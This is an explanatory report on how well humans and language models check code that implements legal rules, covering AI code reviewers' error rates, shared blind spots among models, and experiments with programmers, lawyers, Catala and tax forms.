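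Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* that most AI-written pull requests on GitHub received no review. AI agents did most of the reviews that took place, and people often took part by instructing an agent instead of assessing the code themselves. Many GitHub projects are small or experimental, so a government agency should have stricter review habits. But an agency that counts reviewed changes needs to know whether a person or an AI agent reviewed them.

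### Reverted changes and misread rules

He and colleagues also looked for signs that more bad code was getting through. The share of pull requests that reverted, or undid, an earlier change fell slightly. Within 7 or 14 days of merging an AI-written change, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that these measures miss defects, incidents and code that is hard to maintain.

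The measures are especially weak for misreadings. A change is reverted only if someone notices a problem and traces it to that change. People usually notice a crash, but when the SNAP program refuses Maya, the refusal looks normal, and the official who checks it may share the misreading. Maya may assume the office is right. If she appeals and wins a year later, a programmer will probably correct the line in a new pull request, which counts as neither a revert nor a fix within 14 days.

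The number of reverts can also grow while the revert rate stays steady or falls. At the usage levels of April 2026, reverts per developer were 1.4 times as high as before, but all pull requests had grown by a factor of 1.8, so the share that were reverted fell. And each revert counts once, whether the mistake affected one applicant or every applicant with a flatmate. A better measure for an agency would be the share of sampled decisions that an expert, working from the law, finds wrong.

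### What developers report about their own reviews

LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, surveyed 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe for its *AI Code Review Report 2026*. CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored the report. Kerner (2026) reports in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* that 47% of respondents said their organisations rely on coding agents to review code those same agents wrote. Only 26% were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as thoroughly as human-written ones.

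Self-review by agents does not always replace human review. In the same survey, 82% said that developers still manually review most or all AI-written code before it is merged. How well they review it is less certain, since 58% said that they understand the intent of the code but not every detail, and 11% mostly check that it runs and passes its tests. The SNAP program would satisfy both groups, because it runs, passes its tests, and is clearly intended to compare a household's income with a limit. Only 22% said that their organisations track defects that reach users, so most respondents' organisations probably don't know how much their reviewers miss.

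*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger survey, with 2,590 usable responses from developers at one large software company, although each question went to only some of them. Of those asked, 71% agreed that their reviews had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, and 56% said they now put more effort into checking whether a change addresses the right problem. This gives some reason for optimism, because such checking is close to validation. But the survey measured effort, and a programmer can put a lot of effort into such checks without knowing what the law requires. Using AI for review was not associated with less difficulty keeping up.

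### Models that judge code against a requirement

An automated reviewer can read every change, so its error rates matter. It can accept wrong code or reject correct code. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Code Review* (Cihan, 2025), an early test, combined both kinds of error in one accuracy figure. Given the problem descriptions, GPT-4o correctly classified 68.5% of 492 model-written pieces of code, and Gemini 2.0 Flash 63.9%.

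Jin and Chen (2025), in *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, gave three models written requirements, each paired with a correct solution, and asked whether the code met the requirement. With the simplest prompt, GPT-4o accepted 52.4% of the correct solutions to HumanEval's tasks. When the prompt also asked it to explain its verdict and fix any fault, it accepted 11.0%.

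One prompt had the model describe the required behaviour, then the code's behaviour, and then compare them. It raised GPT-4o's score to 85.4%, but on MBPP, another set of small Python tasks, it lowered Gemini's from 66.5% to 62.5%. Because the study included no wrong code, the scores measure only how often a model approved correct code. A model that approved everything would have scored 100%, so the higher scores could mean that the models became more accurate or just more lenient.

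Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, paired each correct solution with a buggy one for more than 700 tasks. They used five models and three prompts. The table gives the share of correct HumanEval solutions that each model rejected, followed by the share of buggy ones that it accepted.

| Model | Verdict only | Verdict and explanation | Verdict, explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|
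| GPT-4o | 26.2% / 2.4% | 58.5% / 0% | 73.2% / 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% / 2.4% | 34.1% / 1.2% | 36.0% / 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% / 8.5% | 23.2% / 7.3% | 34.1% / 5.5% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% / 6.7% | 31.1% / 14.6% | 48.8% / 4.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% / 17.1% | 86.6% / 6.7% | 84.1% / 6.1% |

With the longest prompt, most models caught a few more bugs but raised many more false alarms. GPT-4o went from accepting four buggy solutions to accepting none, but it rejected about 120 of 164 correct solutions, up from 43. False alarms were more common on MBPP, where the five models rejected between 35% and 75% of the correct code even with the simplest prompt.

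These rates are inexact. The 2026 paper gives two figures, 36.0% and 46.0%, for Claude Sonnet 4.5's false rejections on HumanEval with the longest prompt. The EvalPlus researchers also found that some of HumanEval's reference solutions are wrong, so some of the rejections may have been correct.

If 10 of an office's 100 programs were wrong and Claude Sonnet 4.5 reviewed them all with the simplest prompt, at the rates in the table it would reject about 10 wrong programs and 24 correct ones. Roughly seven in ten of its objections would be mistaken. Officials who keep checking the rejected programs and finding nothing wrong may stop reading the objections, including the one about Maya.

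Jin and Chen also sorted the reasons the models gave for 4,190 false rejections. Nearly half were claims that the logic was wrong, often with no example of an input that would fail. In about a quarter of the cases, the model had the requirement wrong, either because it had added one that wasn't in the text (14.1%) or because it had misread the text (11.7%). The texts were short descriptions of small functions, and a benefits regulation gives a model many more chances to make these mistakes.

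GPT-4o's explanations were unreliable even when its verdict was right. When it correctly rejected buggy HumanEval code, its explanation described the symptom 98.2% of the time but identified the right type of bug only 59.1% of the time, as graded by GPT-4o itself. A programmer who follows an explanation that misidentifies the bug may repair the wrong line.

To reduce false rejections, Jin and Chen used a filter that runs the reviewer's proposed fix alongside the original program. If both versions pass the tests and behave alike, the fix was unnecessary, and the filter changes the verdict to "accept". It also accepts the original if the original passes and the fix fails. Averaged over the five models, the filter reduced false rejections on HumanEval from 54.8% to 16.3%, but slightly increased the number of buggy programs accepted.

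This filter works only with good tests. Suppose a model rejects the SNAP program and proposes counting only the people who share food with the applicant. The original program passes its four faulty tests, but the corrected version fails the one that expects Maya to be refused. The filter would therefore classify the rejection as an over-correction and approve the original.

### Newer models on scientific code

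Jin and Chen tested models that are now old. In *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance*, Zhou (2026) tested eight more recent models from five companies as reviewers of software for analysing X-ray data. Zhou planted 65 defects, such as a reversed sign, a confusion of degrees with radians, and tests that could never fail. Automatic checks stopped 18. The remaining 47 went to the models, which also received the brief for the new code and could read the rest of the software.

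The models caught between 31 and 46 of the 47 planted defects. GPT-5.6 Sol caught the most, including all 15 wrong calculations that the code's own tests had missed. It also rejected 40 of 69 changes that contained no planted defect, while at least one other model rejected none. The three GPT models caught the most defects and rejected the most changes without planted defects, so the older trade-off between missed bugs and false alarms remains.

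Newer models' false alarms may be more useful, however. All 113 of the GPT models' false rejections included an objection that the tests were inadequate, and most of the objections identified real weaknesses in the tests or code. Addressing such a rejection takes time but may improve the code. The verdicts also varied when the same change was resubmitted, so a single approval is weaker evidence than it appears.

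Catching 46 of 47 defects is far better than the reviewers of 2022 managed, although the tasks were too different for a direct comparison. The experiment also favoured the models. Of the 15 wrong calculations that the tests missed, 11 came from objections that the system's own reviewing model had raised in earlier work, so this part of the sample could include only errors that a model had already noticed.

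### Whether writer and reviewer miss the same errors

A reviewing model, like a tester, is most useful if it doesn't share the misreadings of the model that wrote the code. Zhou chose a reviewing model from a different company for this reason, but describes the idea that models share blind spots as a conjecture.

*The Specification as Quality Gate* (Zietsman, 2026) reports three very small experiments. In each, models reviewed five Python functions five times without a specification. Each function had one planted bug. In the first experiment, the bugs were textbook mistakes, such as mishandling leap years, and Claude found all of them every time.

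In the second, the code was wrong only by the conventions of a particular field. Claude still found three of the bugs in every run and a fourth in four of the five runs, partly because the code contained hints. It never found the fifth, a function that interpolated interest rates linearly where bond markets use a logarithmic method. Each time, it raised a concern about sorting instead and declared the function correct.

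The third experiment used four reviewers and five more specialised rules. The table shows how many times out of five each reviewer found the bug.

| Rule that the code breaks | Claude | Codex (OpenAI) | Gemini | Amazon Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum reserve fuel for aircraft | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| When the "gas day" begins in energy trading | 5 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| Which medical codes may be a main diagnosis | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
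| Check digit in a ship's identification number | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Electricity billing | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The fuel function swapped the reserves for jets and piston aircraft. In all five runs, Claude reviewed the function and wrongly stated that the swapped values were the official ones. Such a confident explanation could easily persuade a programmer who doesn't know aviation rules.

The reviewers' misses clearly overlapped. Across 25 reviews each, Claude and Codex missed the bug 40% of the time, Gemini 20% and Amazon Q 72%. If the misses had been independent, all four would have missed the same bug only about 2% of the time (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.2 × 0.72). The actual rate was 20%, because all four missed the medical rule, one of the five functions, in every run. That rate is very rough with only five functions, but it shows why four approvals can be worth little more than one when a rule is obscure.

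Using a different brand of model did not reliably catch the bugs that the first one missed. Claude and Codex come from different companies but had identical results, while Amazon Q, which runs on an earlier Claude model, missed bugs that Claude caught. Gemini's success with the fuel rule shows that a second model can help, but nobody could have known beforehand which one to use. Zietsman also cites a 2025 study by Vallecillos-Ruiz, Hort and Moonen that combined models to choose among candidate programs. The models tended to pick the same plausible wrong answer, so a majority vote could discard a correct one.

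Zhou's trials provide slight evidence in the other direction. When the writing and reviewing models both came from OpenAI, the reviewer rejected an average of 2.8 submissions per trial. With writers from other companies, the averages ranged from 1.6 to 2.8, so the reviewer was not obviously more lenient with models from its own company. However, only five trials used OpenAI models for both roles, and a reviewer that rejects often can still miss errors.

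Neither study measures s, the share of a writer's misreadings that a checker repeats. Zhou and Zietsman planted their bugs, so the reviewer judged mistakes the writing model might never have made. A direct test would collect misreadings models make on their own while coding real rules, then have the same model and others review them. The same model may do worse on these than on planted bugs, because whatever led it to misread the rule the first time could still affect it during review.

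Zietsman's second experiment suggests that giving the reviewer a specification is more practical than changing the reviewer. In the first run, the descriptions at the top of the functions happened to state the correct conventions, and Claude compared the code with them. Zietsman removed the descriptions because they turned the exercise into a test of review with a specification. For the SNAP program, providing a specification would mean giving the reviewer the text of the regulation, including the household definition, as well as the code and the prompt. The reviewer would still have to interpret the text correctly, which the models Jin and Chen tested often failed to do with much simpler requirements.

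## Experiments with programmers and lawyers turning law into code

People misread legal texts too, and a common remedy is to put a lawyer on the programming team. In *Code-ifying the Law*, Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024) watched fifteen small teams turn the same piece of American bankruptcy law into software. Six teams included a law student, and five of those still built a tool that gave wrong or incomplete advice.

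### Fifteen teams and three kinds of debt

A person who goes bankrupt in the US can have many debts cancelled, but not those listed in section 523(a) of the Bankruptcy Code. The teams worked from an excerpt of that section that covered debts from fraud or theft, child support and alimony, and education debts such as student loans. A court can still cancel student loans if repaying them would impose an "undue hardship" on the debtor and the debtor's dependents.

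Nine teams had only programmers (five people working alone and four pairs). The other six paired a programmer with a second- or third-year law student who had some professional legal experience. The programmers were students or recent graduates who had worked in industry. Each team had up to five hours to build a website that asks people about their debts and predicts whether the excerpt applies to them. Escher and colleagues recorded screens and conversations and saved a copy of the code every thirty seconds, so they could often trace a mistake to the moment someone made it.

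Afterwards, they tried each tool on invented debtors with different combinations of debts. Only two of the fifteen tools gave correct and complete advice on all three kinds of debt. One came from a mixed team and the other from a pair of programmers.

### A debtor with two kinds of debt

Suppose Dana owes both child support and student loans, and repaying the loans would be an undue hardship. The law considers each debt separately, so Dana must keep paying child support but can ask the court to cancel the loans. Some programmers thought instead that anyone who had ever paid child support was ineligible for bankruptcy. Their tools asked nothing about other debts once a user mentioned child support. In simplified form, and leaving out fraud, such a tool works like this:

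```python
def advise(owes_support: bool, owes_loans: bool, hardship: bool) -> str:
    if owes_support:
        return "Child support survives"
    if owes_loans and hardship:
        return "Student loans may be cancelled"
    if owes_loans:
        return "Student loans survive"
    return "Neither rule applies"
```

| Debtor | Correct advice | The program's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Child support only | Support survives | Support survives |
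| Student loans, no undue hardship | Loans survive | Loans survive |
| Student loans, undue hardship | Loans may be cancelled | Loans may be cancelled |
| Both, undue hardship (Dana) | Support survives, loans may be cancelled | Support survives |

The program passes the tests for the three debtors with one kind of debt and for someone with neither, and together these tests cover every line and branch. Dana's case fails because the function stops at the first `return`. The three kinds of debt in the excerpt can combine in eight ways, and a tester who tries one kind at a time misses the four that include more than one.

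Several teams misread the student loan clause as a way to escape debts from fraud. Under the tools they built, a fraudster who enrolled in a course would owe nothing. One programmer objected that this reading didn't seem right, but added, "that seems like what it's saying."

The pair of programmers who got it right also misread the clauses at first. One thought the clauses depended on each other. The other looked up the section, found an explanation from a consumer law nonprofit, and convinced the first that they didn't.

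### Definitions from the wrong law

The programmers spent a median of about 7 minutes researching the law online, compared with 31 minutes for the law students. The programmers usually searched for single words from the excerpt without naming the statute. One searched for "dependents", found pages about tax law and looked no further, not realising that bankruptcy law defines the word differently. A test written by the same person would not have revealed the misreading, as with "household" in the heating grant.

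Escher and colleagues don't say how this search affected the finished tool, but two teams' tools contain a definition from the wrong law. These teams searched for "undue hardship", found the phrase in the Americans with Disabilities Act, and copied that wording. The pages they consulted referred to "employers", not "debtors", which should have warned them.

### What the teams did with "undue hardship"

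Even the right sources don't give a single definition of undue hardship. Most federal appeals courts follow the Brunner test, which requires debtors to show that they couldn't maintain a minimal standard of living while repaying, that this is likely to last, and that they have tried in good faith to repay. Two use a more lenient test based on all the circumstances, and under either test a judge has to decide each case.

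| Treatment of "undue hardship" | Programmer-only teams (9) | Mixed teams (6) |
|---|---|---|
| Left it out, so no student loan could be cancelled | 1 | 0 |
| Left users to interpret it | 6 | 0 |
| Used the definition from disability law | 2 | 0 |
| Replaced the courts' tests with stricter ones | 0 | 5 |
| Told users to ask a lawyer | 0 | 1 |

Legal training clearly affected what the teams noticed. All six mixed teams recognised that the phrase was ambiguous, and none of the programmer-only teams did. If the law students had made no difference, the chance that the six teams that noticed would be exactly the six mixed teams is 1 in 5,005.

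The resulting tools were not accurate, however. The law students thought a computer needs sharp categories, so they narrowed the courts' tests until they seemed easy to code. Many replaced "minimal standard of living" with the federal poverty line, although courts have cancelled the loans of people above it. Another tool asked users whether they would be unable to afford food, water or basic necessities, but judges have allowed debtors more than that, including small pleasures such as watching television or keeping a pet.

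These teams were making policy choices, and all five made the rule harsher. Five teams are too few to show that coders generally do this, and Escher and colleagues suggest researching the question further. The remaining mixed team instead referred users to a lawyer, which is less convenient but doesn't turn anyone away under an invented standard.

### How correct knowledge got lost

The law students made no incorrect statements when they discussed the law directly, and several correctly explained how the clauses fit together. Much of the trouble arose in communication between them and the programmers. When spoken instructions led to confusion, five of the six mixed teams switched to a written plan, such as an outline of questions, a flowchart or a rough version of the code. These plans served as specifications, and most had gaps. Some didn't cover how to handle a person with several kinds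 of debt, so the programmer had to guess. One law student's flowchart ended as soon as a user reported a debt from fraud, without checking for child support or student loans.

The programmers treated these plans as final. In one team, the law student noticed that the tool jumped to the wrong question. The programmer pointed to the outline and replied that any problem must be in the questions, and the team left the tool as it was. But programmers also departed from the plans. The one who worked from the flowchart removed some of its messages and paths and added others.

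By contrast, in the mixed team with the correct tool, the law student read court decisions aloud and returned to the meaning of the law several times. The student also asked how the code files worked, and eventually wrote the plan as a series of `if` and `else if` statements. The finished tool put together separate advice for each kind of debt, so it could handle any combination.

Every team tested its tool, but in half of the mixed teams the law student didn't take part in the testing. One programmer mentioned checking for bugs, and the law student replied, "it doesn't seem like you need my help for that." Another team found an error during testing. When the programmer ran the tool again with slightly different inputs, the error didn't reappear, and the law student accepted that it was gone.

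The law students on these teams could have served as the oracle, but the teams didn't use them that way. There are eight combinations of debts, and splitting the four that include student loans by whether there is undue hardship gives twelve cases. A law student could have written down the expected advice for all twelve, taking the hardship finding as given, and compared it with the tool's advice. When asked after the session whether courts could use the tool, one programmer proposed something similar, that a lawyer should first check each of its ten or so outcomes.

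### How confident the participants were

After the sessions, 16 of the 19 programmers and four of the six law students said they would put their tool on a website that gives legal advice to the public. Escher and colleagues also asked whether a busy local court could use the tool to decide cases, with clerks recording its output as the official outcome. Fifteen of the programmers and none of the law students agreed.

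At least 13 of those 15 programmers had helped build a faulty tool, because only three programmers worked on the two correct ones, and one of the three refused. Some of the programmers expected testing to remove any remaining bugs, by which they meant faults in the code. They did not plan to check again whether they had understood the law.

Two programmers in mixed teams who had discussed the law at length with their partners refused to let a court use their tools. After more than 20 minutes of explanation, one wrote, "I am unsure about my understanding of the law." Another programmer, whose partner spent less than a minute explaining the statute, was happy to reduce the judges' workload. A programmer's confidence is therefore poor evidence that such a program is right when a manager is deciding whether to release it.

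### What one in six against one in nine can show

One of the six mixed teams built a correct tool, and so did one of the nine programmer-only teams. Escher and colleagues write that including a legal expert did not lower error rates. This is true of these fifteen teams, but they are very weak evidence about teams in general.

If having a law student on the team made no difference, the two correct tools would be a random pair from the fifteen. Of the 105 possible pairs, 15 consist of two tools from mixed teams, so both correct tools would come from mixed teams by luck one time in seven. With only two correct tools, no split could have provided good evidence that law students help.

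The study could also easily have missed a large benefit. Suppose that a law student triples a team's chance of success, from one in nine to one in three. The chance that six mixed teams would still produce at most one correct tool is

(2/3)^6 + 6 × (1/3) × (2/3)^5 ≈ 0.35.

A study would need roughly 55 teams of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting even this large an effect.

The results do show that having a law student on the team does not guarantee success. Five of the six such teams failed, which gives a 95% confidence interval for their failure rate of about 36% to nearly 100%. Even 36% would be far too high for software that advises people about their debts.

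The setting also limits how widely the results apply. The participants were students or recent graduates who worked together by video for a few hours, and nobody required them to write unit tests. Escher and colleagues liken these conditions to those of nonprofit projects and legal hackathons, and warn against applying the results to companies with large budgets and long experience, such as the makers of tax software.

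The sessions took place in 2021, before ChatGPT, and no team used a language model. A current model would probably research a statute more thoroughly than a programmer who spends seven minutes on it. But if an official gave a model an outline with the same gaps as the law students', the model would have to fill them with guesses, as the programmers did.

### Coders who agree on terms first

Another way to use legal knowledge is to have lawyers write the code. Early researchers expected few problems with interpretation. *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches* (Burdon, Huggins and colleagues, 2024) recounts that a well-known 1986 paper on coding the British Nationality Act described resolving the Act's ambiguities as a matter of "little difficulty". Later researchers counted 48 possible interpretations of a two-sentence provision. Burdon and colleagues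 also cite a 2021 study by Alice Witt and colleagues, in which people with similar legal training coded the same text in significantly different ways.

Witt and colleagues asked three legally trained research assistants to translate parts of the Australian Copyright Act into a formal language. A coder using this language first defines basic statements, such as "the person owns the copyright", then combines them into if–then rules. The assistants worked alone in the first week. In the second week, they spent two hours agreeing on key terms and then coded different sections of the act on their own.

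*An Empirical Evaluation of a Coding Legislation Methodology* (2025) compares these results with those of two groups of four law students in Dhaka. The students learned a step-by-step method for finding the terms and rules in a legal text. The researchers monitored the groups as they coded some sections, and the groups then coded others without monitoring. The table shows how much the coders' work had in common after the researchers matched terms and rules that differed only in wording or naming. The figures in brackets are from before this matching.

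| Coders | Terms in common | Rules in common |
|---|---|---|
| Witt and colleagues' coders, alone | 40% (4%) | 17% (0%) |
| The same coders, after agreeing on key terms | 85% (58%) | 39% (1%) |
| Groups in Dhaka, without monitoring | 58% (47%) | 38% (18%) |
| Groups in Dhaka, with monitoring | 98% (89%) | 97% (87%) |

When participants agreed on terms, their code shared many more terms, but most of the rules still differed. Some of the remaining differences were harmless, because the language allows several ways to write the same rule. Agreement in Dhaka was near-perfect only when the researchers were monitoring the work, so the monitoring may have contributed as much as the method. Both experiments also used different sections of the act in each condition, so some of the change could be due to easier texts.

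More basically, agreement between coders doesn't show that they are right. The act allows people to use copyrighted works fairly for "research or study". One of Witt and colleagues' coders made this a single condition, while another coded research and study separately. The second version is probably closer to the law, because an Australian court has considered the two words separately, but counting matching terms can't show that.

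Agreeing on terms beforehand can even hide a misreading. If three coders agree that a household is everyone at an address, their programs will match and all three will refuse Maya, the SNAP applicant who cooks separately from her flatmate. If they had worked alone, one of them might have found the definition in the regulation, and the team would have known from the difference what to ask a benefits lawyer. It may therefore be better for coders to write their own versions first, compare them, and then settle the terms.

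Witt and colleagues' coders marked vague terms such as "sufficient acknowledgment" with an asterisk and a note that a person must interpret them. The bankruptcy teams could have used this simple method, which lets the program handle the clear parts of a rule without replacing a judge's discretion with an invented cut-off.

### Writing the program next to the law

Escher and colleagues' mixed teams lost knowledge as they went from the statute to the plan and then to the code. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) describes a similar division of work in French agencies. An agency's lawyers write a detailed specification in ordinary language, and its programmers turn this into code, often without consulting the statute. In interviews at one large administration, the researchers learned that the specification often leaves questions open, so programmers spend hours on the phone with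 the lawyers. The lawyers also write the test cases, but tight budgets limit how many they write and how good the tests are.

Catala is a programming language designed to make a separate specification unnecessary. A Catala file contains the text of the law, with the code for each passage next to it. A lawyer and a programmer work through the file together. The programmer writes the code, and the lawyer explains the law and reviews the result, because Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko don't expect lawyers to program.

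The language also follows the way in which legislatures write laws, with a general rule followed by exceptions. SNAP's household rule is an example, with its exceptions for spouses and for people under 22 who live with their parents, such as Leo. For each case, a Catala program checks which exceptions apply:

- If none applies, it uses the general rule.
- If exactly one applies, it uses that exception.
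- If several apply and the code gives none of them priority, it stops and reports the conflicting passages.

If Leo marries and his wife moves in with the family, both exceptions apply. An ordinary program would use whichever exception its author happened to put first, but a Catala program without a priority rule would stop, and the lawyer could then explain how the exceptions interact.

If nobody has coded the exception for people under 22, however, the program detects no conflict, applies the general rule and treats Leo as a household of one. The layout should make the omission easier to notice, since the passage about people under 22 would be in the file with no code next to it. It helps less with the "dependents" misreading, because the definition the programmer needed was outside the excerpt.

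Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko also wrote a computer-checked proof that a central step in translating Catala into ordinary code preserves its meaning. The proof makes coding errors in that step less likely, but the working compiler uses a separately written version of the step.

Programmers and tax lawyers working together took four two-hour sessions to code about 15% of section 121 of the US tax code, which a lawyer on the project considered one of the hardest sections. At that pace, the whole section would take about 53 hours, though the rest may be easier because the most complicated exceptions come early.

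The paper does not compare teams that use Catala with teams that work from a separate specification. In the bankruptcy study, the law student and programmer on the best mixed team went back to the legal text together, much as teams using Catala do, but that is only one team.

### Small choices in French housing benefits

Catala's developers also tried it on French housing benefits, which were already in operation. More than 5.5 million people receive these benefits, which cost about €18 billion a year, according to slides by Merigoux (2022). The government publishes 80 pages of figures and formulas for calculating them, with six modes of calculation and many special cases. The family benefits agency runs the calculation on a system called Cristal.

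*Rules, Computation and Politics* studies this calculation. Its researchers had no access to Cristal's source code, so they wrote their own version of the program and took their questions to the ministry officials who draft the housing rules. The paper identifies three kinds of small choices that developers make without noticing when they translate the law into code: imprecision, simplification and "invisibilization", or making something invisible.

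Some choices in the SNAP program fit the plain meaning of these words. The program simplifies "customarily" to a yes-or-no field for sharing food, and its records leave out age, so they can't show whether Leo's exception applies.

The officials couldn't settle every question either. The study found that nobody in the administration had an overview of the whole area of law, and that dealing with errors in the published texts was a normal part of the work. A program can therefore follow the official text exactly and still differ from what its drafters intended. Merigoux (2022) writes in *The Specification Problem of Legal Expert Systems* that it is up to the programmer to capture both the letter and the intent of the law. For housing benefits, this meant asking the people who had written the rules.

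### Whether experts find errors in readable notations

Joint writing works as a check only if the lawyer can spot mistakes in the code. Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko tested this with 18 law students in Paris who had never programmed. The students heard a short introduction to the project and to section 121, then had ten minutes to read the Catala code for the section's first paragraph. They filled in a questionnaire, asked the developers questions for 15 minutes, and filled in the questionnaire again. The researchers had planted one error in the code by changing a "less than or equal to" sign to "greater than or equal to".

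The last question asked whether the students could certify that the code did exactly what the law says. In the second round, seven students answered yes, and two of them spotted the error. The researchers call this "very encouraging" for people with two hours' training, but the other five were willing to certify the code after missing an error that reversed a comparison. With only seven students, the true share who would find the error could be anywhere from about 4% to 71%.

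The students were French and didn't know American tax law, so experienced tax lawyers might do better. On the other hand, the planted error was a coding error, which a careful reader could find by comparing the code with the paragraph next to it. The experiment didn't test whether readers could find a misreading of the law, such as the wrong definition of "dependents". To do that, a reader has to know about a definition that may not be on the page.

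Decision tables are a simpler notation for experts. Each row gives a combination of conditions and the result, as in the table of debtors that includes Dana. Neither the bankruptcy study nor the Catala study tested whether lawyers find errors in decision tables, which matters more now that language models can write them. A missing combination should be easy to notice, since three yes-or-no conditions require eight rows unless some rows cover several combinations. But a column headed "Has dependents" looks the same whether its author used the tax definition or the bankruptcy one. A bankruptcy lawyer could object to the wrong definition only if the heading identified it, for example by citing the section of the law.

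The flowchart in the bankruptcy study shows that readability alone is not a sufficient check. A law student drew it with every box in plain English, but it left out the advice for anyone who owed a debt from fraud along with another kind of debt. Neither the student nor the programmer noticed. Escher and colleagues found such gaps by testing the tools on invented debtors with several kinds of debt.

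## Experiments with language models turning written rules into code

Language models can also get an exception wrong when they turn a rule into code. In 2024, researchers at Georgetown University asked GPT-4o to code Georgia's SNAP rule about who must register for work. One version of the code exempted every caretaker, although the rule exempts only people who care for an incapacitated person or a child under six. Newer models do much better on tax forms, especially when they can compare their programs' output with completed returns. Experiments that start from the law itself have had weaker results, but they used older models.

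### Georgia's work registration rule

Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* (2025) describes the Georgetown experiments. In one, GPT-4o filled in a template of SNAP rules for Georgia, Pennsylvania and Texas. It got every income and asset limit wrong when relying on memory. With access to the states' policy documents, it got nearly every entry right. It still gave the wrong certification period (how long an approval lasts) for Georgia, because the researchers' collection of documents lacked the relevant passage.

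For the coding experiment, the researchers gave GPT-4o an excerpt from Georgia's SNAP manual and checked beforehand that it contained everything the program needed. They tried three ways of asking for a Python program:

- With a short prompt, GPT-4o wrote a program that stopped with an error when it dealt with 16- and 17-year-olds, because it used the applicant's school status without ever asking for it.
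- With detailed instructions, GPT-4o wrote a better organised program that was still only partly correct.
- With separate steps, GPT-4o first summarised the policy, then outlined the program's logic, and then translated the outline into Python. This program did not run.

The separate steps show where the exceptions were lost. The summary stated that people aged 51 to 59 must register but left out the exemptions for those who are medically unfit or care for a child under six. The outline added the mistake about caretakers and omitted "head of household" from the inputs, which caused the crash. The crash prevented the program from deciding anything. If a programmer had added only the missing input, the program might have run and required a medically unfit 55-year-old to register for work.

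The researchers had expected smaller steps to reduce errors, but omissions in each step carried over to the next, much as they did from the law students' outlines in the bankruptcy study. The steps still help a reviewer, because a benefits lawyer could find the missing exemptions in the summary without reading code. When GPT-4o wrote the whole program at once, the researchers often couldn't tell whether it had misread the policy or coded it badly. They had no test cases from policy experts, so they judged the programs by inspection. The experiment covered only one rule and one model, which is too little to estimate an error rate.

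### Programs that ran and applied the wrong rule

*Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Wiles, 2026) gives examples of errors that are harder to notice than a crash. Wiles had the January 2024 version of GPT-4 translate four English rules into Wolfram Language, a programming language with built-in data about the world. Three of the four translations ran but were wrong. GPT-4 did not point out the errors, and Wiles found them only while preparing the paper.

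Under one of the rules, if a manager has a duty to do something, the manager's secretary must write it in the agenda. In Python, GPT-4's version would look roughly like this:

```python
DUTIES = {"attend meeting", "review reports", "conduct evaluation"}

def secretary_must_note(manager: str, action: str) -> bool:
    return action in DUTIES
```

The function never uses `manager`, so the secretary gets the duty no matter who the supposed manager is. GPT-4 had written a test for this, in which Dave is not a manager, with a comment that the secretary should have no obligation. The program still gave the secretary an obligation, and nobody compared the output with the comment. This was a coding error, since the comment shows what GPT-4 meant the program to do. An `assert` instead of a comment would have caught it, and so would a linter that reports unused arguments.

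Another rule required people to leave a room if they were blond or not wearing a tie. The check GPT-4 wrote returned "true" for everyone. Three of the four people in its tests did have to leave, so most of the results looked right. The fourth, Alice, wore a tie and was not blond, but the program returned "true" for her too.

The last rule required a satellite to stay more than 200 kilometres from the International Space Station. GPT-4 used a function that measures distance along the Earth's surface and ignores height. By that measure, a satellite 400 kilometres directly above the station is zero kilometres away and breaks the rule. GPT-4 left no plan to examine, so it is hard to tell whether it misunderstood the rule or the function. A test with one spacecraft directly above the other would have revealed the problem, but a tester would have had to consider height to think of it.

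Four rules and a model that is nearly three years old can't show how often current models make such mistakes.

### One function for each cell of a tax form

Current models did much better in an experiment with American tax forms. In *Law and Order*, Han, Takashima and colleagues (2026) had models turn 26 forms and their official instructions into more than 10,000 lines of Lean, used here mainly as an ordinary programming language.

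Each cell that needs calculating gets its own function. For example, one cell on the form for itemised deductions limits the deduction for state and local taxes. For most filers in 2025, the limit is $40,000. It falls by 30 cents for each dollar of income above $500,000, but never below $10,000. A filer with an income of $550,000 therefore has a limit of $25,000.

The method has five steps:

1. A script lists the cells on the form and creates an empty function for each one.
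2. The model fills in the functions by following the official instructions.
3. The system runs the program on worked tax returns and compares the value in each cell with the expected one.
4. If a cell is wrong, the model rewrites the function for that cell, and the system runs the returns again. This can go on for up to 20 rounds.
5. The researchers freeze the program and test it once on a separate set of returns.

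Comparing every cell is more useful than comparing only the final tax, because an early mistake can change dozens of later values. If the program wrongly calculates a limit of $40,000 for the filer above, and all the earlier cells are right, the fault must be in the function for the limit.

The worked returns in step 3 came from OpenTaxSolver, a free tax program that people wrote by hand. The returns in step 5 came from *TaxCalcBench* (Bock, Molisee and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that tests whether models can calculate taxes themselves. The best model at the time got about a third of the returns right. Analysts at Column Tax, a tax software company, wrote the returns to test the company's own calculation engine, and the engine confirmed the answers. Han and colleagues instead attribute the returns to certified public accountants. A return counts as correct only if every line the benchmark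 checks is correct.

The table shows the share of correct returns for tax year 2025. In the first column, the model calculated each return itself, using web search but no program. In "general debugging", the model revised its program after seeing the results of running it, but the system did not single out a faulty cell.

| Model | No program | Program, first attempt | After general debugging | After cell-by-cell repair |
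|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 | 66% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 64% | 52.5% | 95% | 85% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 48% | 55% | 92.5% | 72.5% |
| Kimi K3 | Not reported | 62.5% | 95% | 85% |
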